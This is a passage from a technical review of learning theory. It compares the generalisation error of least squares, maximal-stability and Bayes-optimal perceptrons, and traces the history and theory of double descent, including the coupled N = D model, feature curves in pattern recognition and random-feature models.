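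When the penalty is instead very large, the student's weights become proportional to the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This is *Hebb's rule*. It involves no matrix inverse and its error has no peak, but the error falls slowly, as 1/√(2πα) at large α according to the review *Neural Networks*.

### Why the widest margin avoids the peak

The minimum-norm student and the maximal-stability perceptron solve similar problems when α is below 1. The first is the shortest weight vector for which

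y^μ (w·x^μ) = 1

on every training example. The second is the shortest for which

y^μ (w·x^μ) ≥ 1.

If the smallest value of y(w·x) is fixed at 1, a shorter w gives a wider margin after rescaling to the standard length √N. The two problems differ only in that the equation also rules out values above 1.

With few examples this hardly matters. After rescaling, all the training examples are the same distance 1/√q from the minimum-norm student's boundary. At α = 0.5 this distance is 1.21, close to the widest margin any student can achieve, 1.26. As α approaches 1, the equations use up the student's remaining degrees of freedom, and its margin falls to 0.17 at α = 0.99 and zero at α = 1, where the widest possible margin is still 0.79.

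Gardner's volume gives the maximal-stability curve. At a fixed α, the set of students that fit every label with a margin of at least κ shrinks as κ rises, until only the student with the widest margin is left. The replica calculation gives the typical overlap between the teacher and the students in the set, and in the limit where the set shrinks to one student, it gives that student's overlap.

The condition for the vanishing point is a small extension of the capacity formula:

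1 − R² = 2α ∫ from −∞ to κ of (κ − t)² H(−Rt/√(1 − R²)) Dt.

As in that formula, t is the student's sum on an example left out of training, and κ − t is the shortfall. The factor H, a Gaussian tail probability, makes positive values of t more likely, because a student that resembles the teacher tends to label an example correctly before training on it. At R = 0, H equals ½ and the condition reduces to Gardner's formula for random labels. Each R has a largest κ that satisfies the condition. The widest margin is the largest of these values, and the R at which it occurs is the student's overlap with the teacher.

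Solving this numerically gives an error rate of 0.33 at α = 0.5, 0.27 at α = 1 and 0.19 at α = 2. The error does not peak or change abruptly at α = 1. The widest margin at α = 1 is much larger than the 0.47 possible with random labels, since labels from a teacher are easier to separate.

The same equations give the number of *support vectors* in the maximal-stability perceptron. No training example lies closer to the boundary than a distance κ, and a finite share, the support vectors, lies at exactly κ (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997, *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*). Only the support vectors act as equations for the N unknown weights. There are about 0.41N, 0.62N, 0.82N and 0.96N of them at loads α of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and their number approaches N only as α goes to infinity. In least squares every example acts as an equation, so the number of equations passes N at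 α = 1.

### How fast the error falls with more data

Two other students are useful for comparison. One is a weight vector picked at random from all those that fit the training labels. The other is the *Bayes-optimal* rule, which classifies each new input by a majority vote over all the perceptrons that fit the training labels. It has the lowest possible average error rate.

Two randomly chosen students that fit the training data have the same overlap q with each other as with the teacher. Averaging many such students cancels their differences and leaves a vector of relative length √q. Its overlap with the teacher is still q, so the cosine of the angle between them is q/√q = √q. For large N, a perceptron with these average weights gives the same answers as a majority vote of the students. When q is close to 1, arccos √q is smaller than arccos q by a factor of about √2, so the vote's error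 rate is lower than a single random student's by the same factor. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) finds that this factor also holds when the training labels are noisy.

The replica formulas give these error rates:

| Load α | Least squares, no penalty | Least squares, best penalty | Random fitting vector | Maximal stability | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
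| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Least squares does surprisingly well away from the peak. Without a penalty, it beats the random fitting vector at α = 0.5, 2 and 5. With the best penalty, it is almost as good as the Bayes-optimal rule up to α = 1.

Its weakness appears with plentiful data. Aubin and colleagues find that the error rate of least squares falls as 0.2405/√α, whatever the fixed penalty. Buhot and colleagues give the following rates for the other three at large α:

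- 0.625/α for a random fitting vector,
- 0.5005/α for the maximal-stability perceptron,
- 0.442/α for the Bayes-optimal rule.

Least squares therefore needs about 580 examples per weight to reach a 1% error rate, while the maximal-stability perceptron needs about 50 and the Bayes-optimal rule about 44.

Least squares is slow because the variance of 0.36 from the mismatch never goes away, and averaging over P examples reduces the angle it causes only as 1/√P. The faster rate comes from eliminating students that get any example wrong. Perceptrons at a small angle θ from the teacher occupy roughly θ^N of the sphere. Each misclassifies a random input with probability θ/π, so it classifies all αN examples correctly with probability (1 − θ/π)^(αN). The product of this probability and θ^N is largest at θ ≈ π/α, where the error rate is about 1/α. This count averages V instead of ln V, so the constant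 is wrong, but the power of α is right.

The maximal-stability perceptron comes close to the optimum but does not reach it. Buhot and colleagues explain that the Bayes-optimal weights are the centre of mass of the region of students that fit the examples, and that this centre lies near the region's edge, far from the point with the widest margin. The teacher lies even nearer the edge, because some examples fall arbitrarily close to its decision boundary. In the limit of large N, a single perceptron can achieve the Bayes-optimal error, although the review *Neural Networks* states that a simple perceptron cannot implement the Bayes-optimal rule. Buhot and colleagues derived a loss function whose minimum is such a perceptron, and their simulations agreed with the theory. Aubin and colleagues found that even ordinary logistic regression, with the best penalty at each load, has an error rate only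 about 0.00001 above the optimum.

Worst-case theory does not predict any of this. Aubin and colleagues compared the maximal-stability error with a standard margin-based bound proportional to √(q/α), where q is the squared length per weight that the student needs for a margin of 1. The widest margin shrinks as 1/α, so q grows as α² and the bound gets worse with more data, while the actual error falls as 1/α. The Rademacher bound for the same problem falls, but only as 1/√α.

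### The peak depends on the loss and the data together

Fitting the training data exactly is not enough to cause the peak, even though the peak sits at the load where least squares stops being able to do so. The maximal-stability perceptron labels every training example correctly at every load, and its error falls steadily. The minimum-norm student also labels every training example correctly just below α = 1, but it predicts new labels hardly better than chance.

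A learning rule doesn't have to fit its training labels perfectly to have a low error rate on new inputs. At α = 1, ridge regression with the best penalty misclassifies about 0.3% of its training examples, but its error rate on new inputs is 0.257, against 0.266 for the maximal-stability perceptron. Buhot and colleagues mention other learning rules that misclassify some training examples and still generalise better than the maximal-stability perceptron.

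Whether a peak appears depends on the teacher as well as the loss function. Krogh and Hertz found that least squares has no peak when the teacher is linear and noiseless. Replacing the teacher's output by its sign creates the peak, even though the inputs, the student and the training procedure stay the same. The peak depends on whether the loss requires outputs that the student cannot produce on the data. A linear student can match a linear teacher's outputs, and it can match a perceptron's signs, but it cannot output exactly +1 and −1 on all inputs.

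Loog and colleagues infer from the early results that some losses may not exhibit double descent. For labels from a noiseless perceptron, Aubin and colleagues found no peak with the hinge or logistic loss, both of which lead to the maximal-stability perceptron as the penalty goes to zero. They attribute the absence of a peak to the data, which a perceptron can always separate. The conclusion does not hold for data without this property, and Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, found double descent in logistic regression as well.

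The threshold's position also depends on both the loss and the labels. Kini and Thrampoulidis compared squared error and logistic loss on the same noisy labels. For squared error, the threshold is at P = N whatever the labels. For logistic loss, it is the load at which a perceptron can no longer separate the two classes. This load is always above 2, Gardner's value for random labels, and it rises as the labels follow the teacher more closely.

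## What follows when the number of parameters equals the input dimension

Under the coupling assumption, N = D, each input component has exactly one weight in the student and one in the teacher, so enlarging the student also enlarges the inputs and the teacher's rule. The assumption is harmless for a learning curve, where only the number of examples changes, but it matters a great deal when the same formula is used to predict how the error depends on model size.

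### Where the calculations use the assumption

In 1991, Krogh and Hertz began with a general feed-forward network, in which the number of weights differs from the input dimension, and set the two equal only when they turned to the linear student. Their NetTalk network, for example, had 182 input units and about 8,400 weights.

In the replica calculation for ridge regression, as in Gardner's, N is both the number of weights, which sets the dimension of the volume of students, and the number of input components, which appears in the average over the data. Because these two numbers are equal, α = P/N is the only ratio in the result, where P is the number of training examples. A model whose number of parameters N differs from its input dimension D has two ratios, P/N and P/D, and its error can depend on both.

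The eigenvalue calculation assumes that the number of parameters equals the input dimension when it uses XXᵀ to describe both the data and the student. The matrix gives the spread of the training inputs and also the curvature of the linear student's training error along each direction of weight space. When an eigenvalue is zero, the examples do not determine one combination of weights. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so an error in that combination affects the student's predictions on them.

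The results for least squares on yes-or-no labels inherit the assumption, since they reuse the linear formulas.

### The error as the model grows

Take a fixed training set of P = 100 examples, with σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2. In terms of N, the excess error of the minimum-norm student is

σ²N/(P − N) for N < P,

σ_w²(1 − P/N) + σ²P/(N − P) for N > P.

The table splits this error into what comes from the part of the teacher that the student never learns and what comes from the noise that it fits. The last column gives the excess error of ridge regression with the best penalty, γ = 0.2.

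| Weights N | Unlearned part | Fitted noise | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.36 |
| 125 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
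| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Without a penalty, the error rises from the smallest model to the threshold. The student and teacher always have the same number of weights, so even a student with a single weight can represent its teacher exactly. The student's only error comes from noise, which adds more error as the number of examples per weight shrinks. In the textbook picture, the error falls at first because a model that is too small cannot represent the rule.

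The smallest model therefore does best. Any student with 77 or fewer weights has a lower error than the best student beyond the threshold.

Beyond the threshold, the fitted noise shrinks as N grows, because a student with more weights can fit the same labels with a shorter weight vector. But the examples also cover a smaller share of the directions. The total error reaches a minimum of 0.69 at about N = 181 and then climbs towards 1.0, the error of a student that has learned nothing. Cleaner labels make this dip deeper but move it closer to the threshold. With σ² = 0.01, the minimum is 0.19 at N ≈ 111, and students with fewer than 95 weights still do better. If the noise variance is at least as large as σ_w², there is no dip, and the error falls towards σ_w² from above. The largest model then has the lowest error of those beyond the threshold, but only because it barely responds to the data.

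The best penalty removes the peak, and the dip goes with it. What remains is a steady rise from 0.02 towards 1.

Advani and colleagues conclude that overtraining is worst when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and that making the network either smaller or larger reduces it. Overtraining is the extra error that comes from training for too long, and for the linear student it is close to the difference between the last two columns. This difference shrinks beyond the threshold, from infinity at N = 100 to 0.08 at N = 200 and 0.02 at N = 400. But the best achievable error more than doubles over the same range, from 0.36 to 0.80, so in the coupled model a larger network is less prone to overtraining but predicts worse.

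The shape of the error curve also depends on whether the number of examples or the number of parameters varies. If the student has 100 weights and the training set grows, the error falls, rises to the peak and falls again, which is double descent. If the training set is fixed at 100 examples and the number of weights grows, the same formula gives an error that rises to the peak, falls and rises again, so there is only one descent.

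### A larger model has a harder task

Each row of the table has a different teacher. At N = 50, the student has to find 50 unknown weights from 100 examples. At N = 200, it has to find 200 weights from 100 examples, which leave half the directions undetermined.

So the table cannot be used to choose a model for a given data set. Suppose the data have 200 components and a student is trained on only 50 of them. Three quarters of the signal lies in components the student does not use and acts as additional label noise, raising the noise variance from 0.2 to 0.95. The excess error is 1.70, the sum of 0.75 for the missing signal and 0.95 for the fitted noise. That is far above the 0.20 in the table for N = 50 and the 0.70 for a student that uses all 200 components.

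The shape of the curve at large N also depends on the convention of keeping the total signal fixed as N grows. Each component then carries a smaller share of the signal, 2% at N = 50 and 0.5% at N = 200. This convention is natural for taking the limit of infinite N, but others are possible.

Suppose instead that every component brings a fixed amount of signal, 0.01, so that the total is again 1 at N = 100 but grows in proportion to N. The signal-to-noise ratio then rises from 2.5 at N = 50 to 10 at N = 200. Beyond the threshold, the excess error becomes

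(N − 100)/100 + 20/(N − 100).

The error reaches its minimum of 0.89 at N ≈ 145, then grows without limit. It is 1.2 at N = 200 and 9.0 at N = 1,000. The last two values are 0.60 and 0.90 of the total signal, so the larger student still does worse relative to its task.

Nothing changes below the threshold, where the formula does not contain the signal. The peak also stays at N = 100. No choice of scaling produces a first descent, because a first descent requires small models to miss part of the rule.

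### Adding inputs that carry no information

The coupled curve also applies when the rule stays the same as N grows. For Gaussian inputs with independent components of equal variance, no direction is special, so the average error depends on the teacher's total signal and not on how that signal is distributed among the weights. A teacher that uses a single component therefore gives the same curve as one that uses all N equally, provided the total signal is the same. With the single-component teacher, each step in N adds an input unrelated to the label.

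This version changes how hard it is to find the useful input. The minimum-norm student treats all components alike, and when the number of examples P is smaller than the number of weights N, it recovers on average only a fraction P/N of the correct weight. With 100 examples and 10,000 inputs, this fraction is 1%.

Useless inputs can nevertheless help a student at the threshold. The pattern recognition researchers Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin described this in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*. Their classifier, the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, is equivalent to minimum-norm regression on the class labels. They knew that its error falls, rises to a maximum where the number of examples equals the dimension, and then falls again. According to Loog and colleagues, Skurichina and Duin had shown in experiments that adding random features can improve the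 classifier at that maximum.

The regression formula gives the same result. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 200 without adding any signal lowers the excess error from infinity to 0.70.

Random inputs with a small variance work better still. Suppose an input of average squared length one receives a very large number of extra random components with total variance γ. The extra components of any two examples are almost orthogonal, so they hardly affect the similarity between the examples. They only add γ to the squared length of each example, which changes the student's original weights in the same way as a ridge penalty of γ. The weights on the extra components have almost no effect on new predictions, so a student with 100 original inputs and a million parameters can behave like one with 100 parameters and a ridge penalty of γ. With γ = 0.2, its excess error at P = 100 falls to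 0.36, the lowest value any ridge penalty can achieve there.

### What Krogh and Hertz expected of nonlinear networks

Krogh and Hertz thought that a network's complexity depends on more than its number of weights. Algorithms of the time removed as many weights as possible while keeping the training error small. Krogh and Hertz argued that this is not always appropriate, and that limiting the growth of the weights is another way to reduce complexity.

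On nonlinear networks with fewer examples than weights, however, they were pessimistic. Suppose that some setting of the weights reproduces the teacher exactly. Fitting P noise-free examples then means solving P equations in N unknowns. If P is below N, the solutions form a surface of at least N − P dimensions, which may be curved and may have several disconnected parts. Near any solution, small changes in the weights change the output f(x) almost linearly, so the analysis of the linear student carries over with the matrix

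A_ij = Σ_μ (∂f(x^μ)/∂wᵢ)(∂f(x^μ)/∂wⱼ)

in place of XXᵀ. This matrix is a sum of P terms of rank one. When P is below N it therefore has at least N − P zero eigenvalues, and along those directions the examples do not determine the weights.

From this they argued that "good generalization should not be expected" when there are fewer examples than weights, which they said agreed with other results and with the "folk-lore" of the time. They still recommended a small weight decay in this region, since it selects the solution with the shortest weight vector. They could not prove that this was the best choice in general, but thought that Ockham's razor probably supported it.

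The count of undetermined directions is correct, but it does not imply the conclusion about generalisation. In the coupled linear student, every undetermined direction in weight space is also a direction in which new inputs vary, so it always causes errors. In other models, a weight change that does not affect the training outputs can leave all other outputs unchanged too. For example, if a linear student receives each of its D input components twice, only the sum of the two weights in each pair affects the output. With noise-free labels, D examples determine all these sums, so the student predicts perfectly even though it has twice as many weights as examples.

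Their NetTalk experiment did not test the claim. The network has 26 output units, and each letter in a training word gives one equation per unit, so even the smallest training set, 400 words, supplied more equations than the network had weights.

The belief was also widespread outside physics. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on Duin's pattern-recognition blog 37steps, describes how its author told students for 25 years to avoid spaces of high dimension relative to the sample size, and supported the advice with Cover's counting argument. The author later stopped, calling the advice wrong although the mathematics was right, because neural networks and support vector machines had given good results in too many applications that broke the rule.

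### Feature curves in pattern recognition

Researchers in pattern recognition had long plotted error against the number of features, the measurements that describe each object. They usually used *peaking* to mean that accuracy is highest at some number of features, beyond which the error rises. Jain and Raudys (1992), in *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier*, reviewed peaking for added features and for added neurons. Peaking in this sense is the rising part of the textbook U-shaped error curve, and it does not imply that the error falls again.

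A standard example from G. V. Trunk (1979) has two classes with independent Gaussian features of variance one. Feature i has mean 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other, so every feature helps a little, but later ones help less. The squared distance between the class means grows only as the sum of 1/i, so going from 50 to 1,000 features increases it by a factor of about 1.7. As in the coupled model, the extra features add many unknowns and little signal.

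37steps shows the error of three classifiers on Trunk's example with 25 training objects per class. All three eventually get worse as the number of features grows. Fisher's linear discriminant, a close relative of least squares, also has a sharp error peak at 50 features, where the number of features equals the total number of training objects. The simplest classifier, which assigns each object to the class with the nearest mean, has the lowest error at every number of features. Adding the features in random order removes both the eventual rise in error and the low error before it.

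Researchers in pattern recognition had also faced the problem of a task that changes with the model. G. F. Hughes had studied how the average error over a set of problems depends on their complexity. According to 37steps' *peaking summarized*, Van Campenhout pointed out that the study was inconsistent because the set of problems changed with the complexity. The same objection applies to using the coupled formula as a guide to model size.

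In feature curves on real data, the task mostly stays the same as the number of parameters grows. Each added feature still brings one more weight, so N = D holds for the student, but the objects and their classes don't change. A small student can lack useful features, which makes a first descent possible.

Duin (2000), in *Classifiers in almost empty spaces*, argued that new techniques made it possible to build reliable classifiers from very small samples. Loog and colleagues credit the paper with the first feature curves on real data that closely resemble those of Belkin and colleagues. The classifier was again the pseudo-Fisher discriminant. In Duin's experiments, each new feature gave the student new information about each object as well as a new weight, whereas Belkin and colleagues enlarged their random-feature models by computing more features from the same images.

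### Who found double descent

The forum post *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* states that Belkin and colleagues discovered double descent, and many readers understood their paper as the discovery. The paper offered reasons for the "historical absence" of the phenomenon.

Loog and colleagues objected in a 2020 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They traced double descent to 1989 experiments by Vallet and colleagues and a 1990 theory by Opper and colleagues, and then to Duin's feature curves. They granted that Belkin and colleagues had gone significantly further by finding the pattern in two-layer networks and random forests.

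Belkin and colleagues responded in the same journal that May with *Reply to Loog et al.: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon* (2020). The main issue is whether a peak at P = N amounts to double descent.

Later writers have mostly agreed that double descent dates back to the older work. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least as far as a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues, but does not claim to assign priority. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* credits papers from statistical mechanics with first observing double descent, and a later line of research with recognising its significance for modern machine learning.

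Whether the physicists' curves of 1989 and 1990 count as double descent depends on the definition. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) defines it as a test error that decreases again "with increasing number of parameters". The curves do not meet this definition if, as is usual, they describe a student with a fixed number of parameters and a growing training set. Loog and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is the sample size relative to the model's complexity, which is why physicists plotted the error against α.

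This answer is right about the peak but wrong about the rest of the curve. The peak's position depends on P/N, and by the early 1990s physicists had found the peak, explained it and shown how to suppress it. But in the coupled model, the error descends twice as P grows and only once as N grows, even though both curves come from the same function of α. A learning curve with two descents is therefore not evidence that the error descends twice as the model grows.

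The objection that the early work changed the sample and not the model does not apply to Duin's curves, which vary the number of features on a fixed set of objects. They show that double descent in model size had been published, on real data, well before 2018, so its "historical absence" was a failure to notice it.

Belkin and colleagues were also not the first to study how size affects neural networks. Advani and colleagues, in a manuscript that Advani and Saxe first circulated in 2017, simulated nonlinear networks and found that overtraining was worst when the student network's complexity matched the size of the training set. Making the student either smaller or larger reduced overtraining.

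Belkin and colleagues have the stronger claim to discovering the general pattern. They put the textbook U-shaped curve and the behaviour of very large models on one axis, showed the result for several kinds of model, and argued that the error beyond the peak typically falls below that of the best small model. This last point could not have come from the coupled theory, in which the smallest model always does best.

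## Models in which parameters and input dimension vary separately

In the coupled model, adding parameters to the student also raises the input dimension, which enlarges the task. A theorist can avoid this by fixing the data and letting the student use only part of each input. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) gave each input D independent Gaussian components, or features. The teacher uses all D features and the student uses N of them, so N can vary from 0 to D without changing the data.

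### A student that uses some of the features

The signal in the unused features again acts as label noise. If u is the part of the total signal σ_w² that lies in them, the student faces a coupled problem with N inputs, a signal of σ_w² − u and a noise variance of σ² + u. Hastie and colleagues make the same substitution. Putting it into the finite-size formulas for least squares gives a total error, label noise included, of

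(σ² + u)(1 + N/(P − N − 1)) for N ≤ P − 2,

(σ_w² − u)(1 − P/N) + (σ² + u)(1 + P/(N − P − 1)) for N ≥ P + 2.

Leo Breiman and David Freedman had already derived the upper line in 1983. If the student's features are a random subset, u averages σ_w²(1 − N/D).

The table uses P = 100, D = 1,000, σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2. Its last column is for a different choice of features, discussed later, in which feature j carries a signal proportional to 1/j² and the student uses the strongest features first.

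| Features used N | Unused signal u, random order | Total error, random order | Total error, strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.90 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0.89 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

When features are included in random order, the largest student does best, the opposite of the coupled result. Beyond the threshold, the unlearned signal is u + (σ_w² − u)(1 − P/N) = σ_w²(1 − P/D), which is 0.9 at every N. It doesn't depend on N because the examples determine the signal along P directions, and each direction holds on average 1/D of the signal, whichever features the student uses. Adding features therefore doesn't increase the unlearned signal, and it reduces both the noise from unused features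 and the student's sensitivity to noise. In the coupled model, the unlearned signal is σ_w²(1 − P/N), which grows with N.

The gain is small, though. The student needs more than 650 features to beat one that always predicts zero, which has a total error of 1.2. It can do so only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − P − 1), which is 1.11 here.

The random-order curve also has no first descent. The first feature contributes 0.001 of signal, but fitting its weight to 100 noisy examples adds about 0.012 to the error. Belkin and colleagues call the first descent "degenerate" for this reason.

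When the student takes the strongest features first, the lowest error is again below the threshold, at 0.28 for N = 14. Every student beyond the threshold has a much higher error. Beyond the threshold the error dips and rises again, much as in the coupled model, because the first 200 features hold nearly all the signal and the rest only add unknowns. A very large model is the best choice here only when the features are individually weak and the modeller does not know which of them matter.

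Hastie and colleagues studied the cases in between. They let the unused share of the signal shrink as (1 + N/P)^(−a), so a large a means the early features carry most of the signal. If the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1, the minimum error lies beyond the threshold whenever a is at most 1 plus the inverse of that ratio. At a ratio of 5 and a = 1, the lowest excess error is 0.92, at N ≈ 5.3P, and the error then rises slowly towards 1. But with a tuned ridge penalty, the best size in their main example was close to N = P. Much of the apparent advantage of a very large student was that omitting the penalty raised its error less.

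In another of their models, adding features never increases the error once N exceeds P. Each input has a small number of hidden variables, the label depends on these alone, and every feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. A new feature therefore helps average out the measurement noise without adding unknowns to the task, and the error falls towards its minimum as N/P goes to infinity. The best ridge penalty goes to zero in the same limit.

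Deng and colleagues found similar behavior in classification. When a classifier used a subset of the features, the best number of features was beyond the interpolation threshold in several of their examples, at every signal-to-noise ratio they tried. They also stress that this best number depends critically on the data.

### The random-feature model

In all these models a new weight still comes with a new measurement of the object. The *random-feature model* instead computes any number of features from the same input, as in Belkin's original experiments on images. Its prediction is

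f(x) = a₁φ(θ₁·x) + … + a_N φ(θ_N·x),

where x has D components, φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, and θ₁, …, θ_N are random vectors that never change. Only the N weights a₁, …, a_N learn from the data. This is a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, and N can be anything at all for a given D. The error now depends on two ratios, P/N and P/D.

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the error exactly as P, N and D go to infinity at fixed ratios, using random matrix theory. Their result rests on how φ behaves on a standard Gaussian variable h. It splits into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

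φ(h) = μ₀ + μ₁h + remainder, where the remainder has variance μ_*².

For ReLU, μ₁ is ½ and μ_*² is about 0.091. Random vectors θ in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so the remainders of two different features on the same input are almost uncorrelated. Mei and Montanari proved that replacing the remainder with independent Gaussian noise of variance μ_*² does not change the asymptotic error. With this replacement, each feature is a noisy linear measurement of the input, as in the model with hidden variables.

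Their formula is a ratio of long polynomials, but it simplifies when the ridge penalty goes to zero. Let γ₀ = μ_*²/μ₁², which is 0.36 for ReLU, and take a linear teacher with signal σ_w². For N above P, the excess error is

e = e_∞ + [(1 − s)σ_w² + σ²] · P/(N − P),

with

e_∞ = [(P/D)(1 − s)²σ_w² + s²σ²] / (P/D − s²),

where s, a number between 0 and 1, solves

P/D = s + γ₀s/(1 − s).

The quantity e_∞ equals the error of ridge regression on the D original inputs with penalty γ₀, and s is the share of the teacher's weights that such a student recovers on average. The remainders act as a built-in penalty, as they do in the kernel models that mix rules with facts. N enters only through the factor P/(N − P), the same factor by which the coupled student magnifies label noise.

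For N below P the error is

e = u + (u + σ²) · N/(P − N), with u = (1 − s_N)σ_w²,

where s_N solves the same equation with N/D in place of P/D. This is the large-size form of the subset formula. Here u is the part of the teacher that N random features cannot express even with unlimited data.

Take 1,000 examples of inputs with 100 components, ReLU features, σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2:

| Features N | Excess error |
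|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 315 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.36 |
| 900 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | infinite |
| 1,200 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |
| infinite | 0.022 |

This is double descent in the full sense, because the data and the teacher stay fixed as N increases. The error falls to a first minimum at N ≈ 315, rises to a peak at N = P, and then falls far below that minimum. Mei and Montanari describe their model as the first natural and solvable one in which the best prediction requires many more parameters than examples, without special assumptions about missing features.

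The peak also occurs without label noise. When σ² = 0, the factor P/(N − P) still multiplies (1 − s)σ_w², so both bias and variance diverge at N = P. In the coupled linear student, only the variance diverges, and only if the labels are noisy.

### When a larger model is always better

Mei and Montanari proved that, without a ridge penalty, the error falls as N increases beyond P, whatever the noise. This is visible in the simplified formula, where e_∞ does not contain N. The infinite model can still have a larger error than a small one. With ReLU features, P = D and a noise variance of 5, e_∞ is about 2.5, while a student that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

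With the best penalty for each N, the error fell steadily as N grew, without a peak, in all the cases Mei and Montanari plotted. In these cases, the lowest error over both N and the penalty was at infinite N. They inferred that infinite N is best from plots of the exact formula and did not prove it in general.

For part of the range, though, the answer follows from ridge regression. At infinite N, an additional penalty adds to the built-in penalty γ₀, and the best total penalty on the D inputs is σ²/σ_w². If γ₀ is no larger than this, tuning the additional penalty can reach the optimum, and for a Gaussian teacher and Gaussian noise no method has a lower average error. If the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1/γ₀, the built-in penalty is already too strong, and the best additional penalty is zero. Mei and Montanari's critical signal-to-noise ratio reduces to 1/γ₀, which is 2.75 for ReLU. Above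 this ratio, wide networks that very nearly interpolate their noisy data predict better than wide networks with any fixed positive penalty.

During the table's second descent, the random-feature model needs infinitely many weights to match a linear student with one weight for each of the 100 inputs. Trained on the same 1,000 examples, the linear student has an excess error of 0.2/9, or 0.022. The linear teacher in this example favours the linear student, but a nonlinear teacher would not help the larger model. When P and N are both proportional to D, random features learn only the linear part of the teacher. The nonlinear part acts as label noise and also adds an error that no choice of N removes. Mei and Montanari checked this on 100 inputs with three teachers of equal linear strength: one linear with noisy labels, one containing the square of a component, and one containing the product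 of two components. The three error curves almost coincided.

So within this family of models, the best choice is to make N as large as possible, because a wider random first layer distorts the input less. This result is not a reason to prefer the family over other models.

### The replica result for other losses

Random matrix theory handles squared error, where the solution has an explicit formula. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) uses the replica method for other losses. The steps are the same as in the ridge calculation, but the set of overlaps is different.

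Write F for the D × N matrix whose columns are the vectors θ. After the Gaussian replacement, the student's weighted sum on an input has a linear part, in which the weights act on the original components through the vector Fw, and a noise part, which depends only on the length of w. (Here w stands for the trained weights.) Three numbers then determine the error:

- the overlap of Fw with the teacher,
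- the squared length of Fw, in the D-dimensional space of inputs,
- the squared length of w, in the N-dimensional space of weights.

In the coupled model Fw and w are the same vector, and one length does for both.

Mei and Montanari proved the same replacement for squared error and Gaussian features. Gerace and colleagues obtained it from the replica calculation for general losses and many other feature matrices, as long as no weights line up unusually well with the features. They conjectured that the resulting error formula is exact for any convex loss. With D = 200 and logistic loss, simulations with the original features and with their Gaussian substitutes gave the same curves as the formula.

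The main example is a classifier trained on labels from a teacher perceptron, with three examples per input dimension. Each feature is the sign of a random weighted sum of the input's components. As the number of features N grows, the test error with squared loss peaks when N equals the number of examples P. With logistic loss, it peaks at a smaller N, where a perceptron acting on the features can first separate the two classes.

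Logistic loss approaches zero as the student's output on every example grows with the correct sign. If no weight vector gets every sign right, larger outputs also increase the loss on the misclassified examples, so the best weights stay finite. Close to separability, few mistakes remain to limit the weights, so the weight vector becomes very long and its direction depends on the details of a few hard-to-classify examples. Once the data are separable, the loss can go to zero, and a vanishing penalty selects the classifier with the widest margin, which widens further as N increases.

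In the coupled model, logistic loss has no peak when a noiseless perceptron generates the labels, because the student can always separate the classes. Here the labels are also noiseless, but they are not a linear function of the features, so a student with few features cannot fit them.

The position of the logistic peak depends on P/D. When D is much larger than P, the features are practically independent of the rule that sets the labels, and separation becomes possible at N = P/2, the value Cover and Gardner found. With more examples per dimension, the labels follow the features more closely, and separation needs fewer features per example. Logistic loss gave the lower error in this example, except near its own peak. In the limit of many features, with the best penalties, its error rate was about 0.16, compared with 0.17 for squared error.

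Gerace and colleagues also replaced the independent random vectors θ with orthogonal ones. These always gave a lower error and approached the limit of infinite N with fewer features. Two nearly parallel vectors θ produce almost the same feature, and orthogonality avoids this redundancy.

The same equations can also be read with the N features as the raw data and the D hidden variables as the few quantities that generate them, as when a handful of properties of a scene determine thousands of pixels. The student then has one weight per observed input component, as the coupling assumption requires. Yet it can predict well with fewer examples than weights, roughly as long as D does not exceed P. The trouble with the coupled model at large N therefore comes from the further assumption that every input component varies independently and matters to the teacher, not from the equality of weights and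 inputs in itself.

### Two peaks in one learning curve

When the number of parameters N and the input dimension D vary separately, a peak in test error at P = N, where P is the number of examples, is a different prediction from a peak at P = D. Earlier work had found the peak at P = N in neural networks and the peak at P = D in linear regression, and many papers treated them as the same peak because both mark an interpolation threshold. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) showed that a single random-feature model can have both peaks as P grows. The paper calls the peak at P = D linear and the peak at P = N nonlinear.

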